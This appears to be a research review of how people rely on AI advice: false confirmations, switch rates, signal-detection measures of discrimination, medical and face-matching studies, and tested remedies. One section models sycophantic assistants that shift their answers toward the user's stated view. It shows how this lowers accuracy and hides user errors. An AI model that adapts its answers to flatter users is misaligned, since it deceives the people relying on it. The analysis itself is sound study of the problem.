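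Following a unanimous panel was partly justified, because unanimous answers were right more often than divided ones. But the AIs had been trained on the same 500 past cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisors. The researchers also did not choose which cases produced agreement, so some of the difference in switching may have arisen because the cases were easier or clearer when the AIs agreed.

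#### Parts of one system

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by making agreement unrelated to accuracy. Its 240 participants judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75 percent of the time both when the separate assessments agreed and when they differed.

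When the partial assessments agreed, showing them led people to follow correct advice more often (80 percent of the time, up from 71) but reject wrong advice less often (25 percent, down from 38). When the assessments differed, showing them changed almost nothing. People thus treated agreement as a reason to follow the AI but did not treat disagreement as a reason to doubt it.

On cars where the assessments agreed, the extra information still improved people's decisions by about 4 percentage points, because people followed the AI more often and it was right more often than they were. They did not get better at recognising its mistakes.

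Participants had no way to know that the researchers had made agreement uninformative, and no feedback from which to learn it. Trusting agreement between separate sources is usually sensible, but here both assessments came from the same model, which could apply the same mistaken assumptions to the photographs and the specifications. The exact size of the effect on wrong advice is uncertain because the assessments agreed and the overall advice was wrong for only eight cars.

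### Assistants that adapt to the user's view

People often tell a chat assistant what they think when they ask it a question. If the assistant shifts its answer toward their view (sycophancy), it repeats some of their mistakes, so its errors are no longer independent of theirs. Jaquiery and Yeung warn that people will trust advisors too much when the advice follows their existing beliefs.

A simple model shows what is lost. Suppose an assistant would be right 80 percent of the time by itself, but adopts the user's answer on a fraction *s* of questions, chosen at random. Its accuracy and agreement rate are then

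$$\text{accuracy} = sc + (1-s)a, \qquad \text{agreement} = s + (1-s)\big[ca + (1-c)(1-a)\big]$$

The table gives the results for a user who is right 71 percent of the time.

| | Never adapts | Adapts on half the questions | Always adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | 63% | 81% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the assistant | 80% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong answers it rejects, out of 29 in 100 | 23 | 12 | 0 |
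| Chance that a confirmed answer is right | 91% | 79% | 71% |

When the assistant adapts on half the questions, its accuracy falls by only about 4 points, so an ordinary accuracy test might not raise concern. But it catches only half as many of the user's mistakes, and its confirmations are much weaker evidence that the user is right. A user who knew the assistant's accuracy but assumed its errors were independent of their own would think a confirmed answer had an 88 percent chance of being right, when the true figure is 79 percent. Its rejections are rarer but just as informative as before, because it disagrees only when it has given its own answer.

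Users who judge assistants by how often they agree would prefer one that adapts to their views. The agreeing advisor in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments is a rough model of such an assistant, though it was a simple program that gave no reasons. People were slightly less accurate after its advice than alone, and when they got no feedback, they chose it about as often as the accurate advisor. An assistant that also argues for the user's view might be harder to recognise as merely agreeing, but the experiments did not test this.

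Feedback helped people avoid the agreeing advisor, but people who bring questions to an assistant seldom find out quickly whether the answers were right. They can keep the assistant from simply repeating their view by forming their own answer first and asking the question without revealing it. Both may still make the same mistake, for example if they have relied on the same faulty source.

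## Overreliance and appropriate reliance on AI advice

People give up many of the answers that an AI rejects, and they may come to trust an AI just because it often agrees with them. They rely on it too much when they give up answers that were right, but advice is meant to help them replace wrong ones.

### The four cases

In a task with two options, every question falls into one of four cases. The table shows how many of 100 questions would fall into each if the person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

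| First answer | AI's answer | Type of advice | Questions in 100 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmation | 56 | Keep |
| Right | Wrong | Rejection | 14 | Keep |
| Wrong | Right | Rejection | 24 | Switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Confirmation | 6 | Switch |

If there are more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, so a rejection doesn't guarantee that one of them is right.

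Researchers usually measure reliance with two percentages. One is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right, and a low figure indicates underreliance. The other is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, and a low figure indicates overreliance.

Let *p* be the person's accuracy and *a* the AI's. Let *h* be the share of the AI's right corrections that the person accepts, and *f* the share of its wrong corrections. The two measures are then *h* and 1 − *f*. If people never switch after a confirmation, their final accuracy is

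$$pa + p(1-a)(1-f) + (1-p)\,a\,h$$

Suppose the person accepts half of the AI's right corrections and 30 percent of its wrong ones. In 100 questions, they keep the 56 answers that both got right, keep 9.8 of the 14 right answers that the AI rejects, and fix 12 of the 24 wrong answers that the AI corrects. Their accuracy rises from 70 to 77.8 percent, but they would have reached 80 percent by always copying the AI.

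They still make 22.2 errors. Of these, 12 come from ignoring right corrections, 4.2 from accepting wrong ones, and 6 from false confirmations, where both parties gave the same wrong answer. Neither measure counts the false confirmations, because both are calculated only from rejections.

### False confirmation

False confirmations become more common when the person and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose they have the same accuracies as before but are both wrong on 12 questions instead of 6. If the person responds to rejections as before, the two measures stay at 50 and 70 percent, and final accuracy falls only slightly, to 76.6 percent. The highest accuracy the person could reach, by resolving every disagreement correctly, falls further, from 94 to 88 percent.

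#### A full count from dermatologists

Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published counts for all four cases in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*. In their study, 109 dermatologists had judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its diagnoses.

| First diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Cases | Final diagnosis right |
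|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 93% |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 56% |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 55% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 13% |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 66 to 73 percent, while the AI was right in 80 percent of cases. They kept 131 of the 150 wrong diagnoses that the AI had confirmed, and these made up 32 percent of their final errors.

In the study by Wies and colleagues, the AI was wrong more often on lesions that the dermatologists first got wrong (29 percent) than on those they got right (15 percent). Independent errors would have produced about 100 false confirmations instead of 150. Wies and colleagues describe the AI's correctness and the dermatologists' as independent because the dermatologists made their first diagnoses without seeing the AI's. That stops one from influencing the other, but both can still misdiagnose the same misleading lesion.

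The dermatologists changed 8 percent of the diagnoses that the AI confirmed, which is far more than in most experiments. At least two weeks passed between the two diagnoses, and people do not always judge the same image the same way twice. Some of the changes after a rejection were probably also unrelated to the AI's advice.

The same problem affects a finding about the 15 best dermatologists, who had been more accurate than the AI. In 205 cases, they made 26 errors alone and 38 with its help. The advice may not have caused all of this increase. Each dermatologist had judged only about 14 lesions, so some were probably in the top group partly through luck, and their results would have fallen in the second round even without an AI.

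#### How much harm false confirmation does

False confirmation was a larger problem in an earlier study by Rosenbacke, in which medical professionals used an AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that hardly any of these professionals revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and that these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

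A high share of errors in which the AI confirmed a wrong answer can be a sign that people handle disagreement well. If they resolved every disagreement correctly, these false confirmations would be the only errors left. A high share does not show that the AI caused the errors, since people might have kept the same wrong answers without advice. False confirmation does harm if it makes people more confident in a mistake or stops them from checking it.

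People seem to become more confident in a wrong answer when an AI confirms it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to classify 15 skin lesions as benign or cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's answer. When participants saw only the AI's answer and it confirmed a wrong choice, their confidence rose by 13 points out of 100, about the same as the average rise of 14 points across all confirmations in the experiment.

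Confirmation also makes people spend less time on the evidence. In an online experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations to test whether participants were reading them, and 87 percent missed it. The AI had confirmed all of their first answers on that question, which happened to be right. People who read this quickly would probably also miss a flaw in an explanation that supported a wrong answer.

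Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. When the AI's figure was close to an expert's own mistaken first estimate, the expert's final estimate tended to be closer to the AI's. Half of the images had a time limit, which made the experts rely more on the AI overall but weakened this pattern. The experts also became more confident when the AI agreed with them.

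Part of the pattern could arise without any influence from the AI. An expert who ignored the advice and repeated their first estimate would also end up closest to the AI's figure when that figure was close to their first estimate.

Comparing visible and hidden advice can show how much agreement an AI causes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), some physicians saw an AI's suggested diagnosis, while for others the AI ran in the background without showing its suggestion. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57 percent of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 40 percent if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement with wrong suggestions may therefore have been errors the physicians would have made anyway.

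### Willingness and discrimination

Two people may accept the same number of an AI's corrections, but one may accept mostly the right ones while the other chooses almost at random. *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, separates a person's general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It uses signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy.

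In this model, each correction gives the person some impression of how likely it is to be right, and they accept it if the impression is strong enough. Right corrections make a stronger impression on average, but there is a lot of overlap. The ability to tell them apart, called discrimination, is

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

and the person's reluctance to accept advice is

$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(h) + z(f)\big]$$

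*z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong corrections at the same rate has a *d′* of 0. A positive *b* means a person tends to keep their own answer, and a negative *b* means they tend to accept the AI's.

The person in the example has a *d′* of 0.52 and a *b* of 0.26. Suppose they cannot improve their discrimination but can choose how willing they are to accept corrections. The AI offers 38 corrections in 100 questions, and 24 of them are right, so the person should accept most of them. At the best level of willingness, they would accept about 90 percent of the right corrections and 78 percent of the wrong ones, which would raise their accuracy from 77.8 to 80.7 percent.

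By the usual measure, this person's overreliance has become much worse, because they now accept 78 percent of wrong corrections instead of 30, yet they make fewer mistakes. A sensible policy can lead someone to accept wrong corrections if they can't reliably tell which ones are wrong. Better discrimination would help this person more than accepting more corrections does. If they kept their original reluctance but doubled their *d′*, they would be right on about 81.5 percent of questions.

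#### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopy. Three contained judgments of online reviews, and the other three covered deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52 to 87 percent.

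People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21 percent of all cases the AI disagreed and was right, and in 13 percent it disagreed and was wrong. On average, people accepted 34 percent of its right corrections and 20 percent of its wrong ones. These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a *b* of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to accept advice.

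Which of these problems mattered more depended on the task. In the fake hotel review dataset, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so they could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In the book review dataset, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Their willingness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so they needed to get better at recognising when the AI was right.

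People with low accuracy had the most to gain from advice, but they were not systematically more willing to accept it than people with high accuracy.

A weakness of these estimates is that different people answered with and without the AI in four of the datasets, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing an answer. They instead used the difference between the groups to infer how often people accepted advice, and they counted any apparent movement away from the AI as zero.

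### Switch rates outside dot tasks

We can learn little from a switch rate alone, as two recent experiments with similar rates show. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched answers after 43.6 percent of these rejections.

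Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out from data such as grades and tuition debts. Participants switched their answers after 42.9 percent of rejections and 0.68 percent of confirmations.

The table separates the rejections by whether the AI was right. It also includes Cao and colleagues' experiment, the dermatologists and the average over the ten datasets, one of which contains the same dermatologists' decisions without explanations. The values of *d′* and *b* are calculated from the overall rates, so they are approximate.

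| Task | Switched, all rejections | Switched, AI right | Switched, AI wrong | *d′* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces | 44% | 59% | 16% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Predicting student outcomes | 43% | 48% | 34% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Skin lesions, untrained people | 53% | 53% | 53% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Skin lesions, dermatologists | 52% | 55% | 44% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Ten datasets | 29% | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

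People switched answers at almost the same overall rate in the first two rows, but those matching faces were much better at choosing which corrections to accept. They gave up 16 percent of the right answers that the AI rejected, while people predicting student outcomes gave up twice that share.

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, untrained participants were equally likely to switch answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 53 to 67 percent, because the AI was right on 12 of the 15 lesions. Frequent switching also helped in Sanchez and colleagues' study, where participants had a very accurate partner, but it reduced accuracy in Holbrook and colleagues' study, where a robot gave random advice.

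A much higher switch rate can also be justified. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79 percent of the 499 cases where it differed from theirs. When they accepted it, the AI's diagnosis was right 96 percent of the time.

#### Radiographers who would not change their minds

Low switch rates are just as hard to interpret. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed 18 sets of X-ray images to each of 12 British radiographers trained to write diagnostic reports. For each set, the radiographers gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's classification of normal or abnormal and a heatmap of the areas it had used. When asked whether the AI's feedback would change their mind, they answered "yes" in 2 of 216 cases and "maybe" in 35.

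The 2 changes of mind in 216 cases are weak evidence of extreme reluctance to switch, because the 216 include all the cases in which the AI agreed with the radiographer. The radiographers reported complete disagreement with the AI's verdict in only 23 cases. If both changes of mind came from those 23, the switch rate after a rejection would be about 9 percent. The radiographers also only reported whether they would change their mind, and they might act differently with a patient waiting.

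The study also cannot show whether the radiographers should have changed their minds more often. The researchers had no confirmed diagnoses for the images, so they took the radiographers' majority opinion as the right answer. If most of the radiographers made the same mistake and the AI disagreed, the researchers would count the AI as wrong.

### Testing the remedies

Explanations can make an AI more persuasive without helping people recognise bad advice, even though designers often add them for that purpose. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants with no previous experience of AI who saw written explanations switched their answers after 77 percent of rejections when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. Participants with experience were more selective, switching after 51 and 37 percent.

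The dermatologists left 170 of 359 wrong diagnoses uncorrected when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and 160 when they also saw its explanation, a difference of 3 percentage points. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall effect of explanations on discrimination or willingness. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a newer study of clinicians and laypeople in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

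#### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's answer immediately may never form their own. Asking them to answer first should reduce this risk. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked these designs less.

Kokje and colleagues tested the idea with 86 people, who each judged 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with the AI's answer on the screen from the start, and 40 where they answered before seeing the AI's answer. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of pairs. Advice improved accuracy in both conditions, but the difference between them was not significant. The table shows the errors in the two conditions with advice, as a share of all trials.

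| Error | Advice shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Went against a right AI | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI's answer | Cannot be separated | 0.9% |
| First answer already matched a wrong AI | Cannot be separated | 1.9% |
| Total agreement with a wrong AI | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, because people switched to a wrong answer on only 0.9 percent of trials. But that figure leaves out trials where the AI confirmed an answer that was already wrong. When those are included, people who answered before seeing the advice agreed with a wrong AI more often than people who got the advice without delay, and they were significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong.

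Judging from their first answers, people would have made the AI's mistakes on about 1.9 percent of trials without any help. Showing wrong advice at once therefore seems to have added only about 0.2 percentage points to that rate, compared with 0.9 when people answered first. Answering first helped mainly by reducing errors when the AI was right. These comparisons are uncertain because each participant saw only three wrong predictions in each condition.

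Answering first can also make people more attached to their answer. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch when the AI rejected it.

#### Advice on demand

Kokje and colleagues also let people decide when to see the advice. In an experiment with 80 participants, the AI's answer appeared at once on half the trials and only on request on the other half. People requested it on 27 percent of the trials where they had the choice, and their overall accuracy was no better or worse than when they always saw it.

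Two effects seem to have cancelled out. When people did not ask for the AI's answer, they avoided its mistakes but also missed its correct answers. When they did ask, they were more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw its answer automatically. They probably asked because they were undecided, and so had little basis for resisting bad advice.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could also ask how similar it had rated the two faces. They asked on 12 percent of the trials where the verdict was right and 20 percent of those where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. The ratings did not improve overall accuracy. People who asked for them were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right. They may have asked because they already doubted the verdict, so this does not show that the ratings misled them.

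#### Displayed uncertainty

Showing an AI's confidence could help people identify its weaker advice. Cao and colleagues compared four displays: no confidence score, the AI's raw score, a score adjusted to match its real accuracy, and the adjusted score expressed as a frequency. The frequency display read, for example, that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

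None of the displays reduced overreliance. Participants accepted wrong corrections 44 percent of the time with no score, 50 percent with the raw score, 61 percent with the adjusted score and 57 percent with the frequency. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The frequency display did help in other ways. It was the only display with which people switched more often when the AI was more confident. It also seemed to keep people from becoming surer when the AI confirmed a wrong answer. In those cases, confidence fell by 2.5 points with the frequency display, but rose by 10 with the raw score and 13 with no score. When the AI confirmed a correct answer, confidence rose by similar amounts with every display.

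This is promising, but it comes from only about a dozen people per display and three lesions that the AI misclassified. The frequency message also contained a second, lower number, which may have made people more cautious regardless of the format. No display can help much when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, it gave one cancer a raw score of 94 percent for being benign, although 86 percent of participants had first recognised it as cancer.

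#### Independent answers and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's advice. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI.

In the example, suppose the second person is also right 70 percent of the time and everyone's errors are independent. The accuracy of the group is

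$$0.56 + 0.14 \times 0.7 + 0.24 \times 0.7 = 0.826$$

The tiebreaker is right more often than the person with advice (77.8 percent) or the AI alone (80 percent). When the person's first answer is right and the AI is wrong, the tiebreaker and the person with advice both choose the right answer 70 percent of the time. The whole improvement over advice therefore comes from cases where the AI correctly disagrees with the person. The tiebreaker sides with the AI in 70 percent of those cases, while the person with advice accepts the correction in only half.

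Berger and colleagues simulated the method by combining answers that people had already given without AI. It was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Compared with advice that came with explanations, the method was better in 11 of 16 experimental conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. All three of the worse results came from the hotel reviews, where a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

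In the real data, tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where it was right, but went against it in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong, compared with 80 percent for people who had received its advice. If everyone's errors were independent, the tiebreakers would have been equally accurate in both situations. Cases that mislead an AI evidently tend to mislead people too, so the example's 82.6 percent is probably too high.

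The reported averages imply that the method was right about 77 percent of the time, roughly as often as the AI alone. A very accurate AI would do better without the vote. Two people who are each right 70 percent of the time are right about 84 percent of the time when they agree, if their errors are independent. Letting them outvote an AI that is right 95 percent of the time would therefore usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

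The method also requires a second person as a tiebreaker in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, the results were worse than with ordinary AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. Nobody in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker, and someone who knows they see only disputed cases may judge them differently.

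The method cannot correct a false confirmation because it accepts every answer on which the first person and the AI agree. Doctors and ethicists have debated this problem. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues describe Kempt and Nagel's proposal to let an AI provide the second opinion unless it disagrees significantly with the doctor. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even if the AI agrees with the doctor. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise doctors to decide before consulting the AI.

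In the example, the AI confirms 62 of the 100 answers, of which 56 are right and 6 are wrong. If a second doctor who is right 70 percent of the time checked every confirmed answer, they would object to about 4 of the wrong answers, but also to about 17 of the right ones. Only one objection in five would be justified, so each would need further investigation, such as another test. The second doctor would catch even fewer of the wrong answers if they tend to make the same mistakes as the first doctor and the AI.
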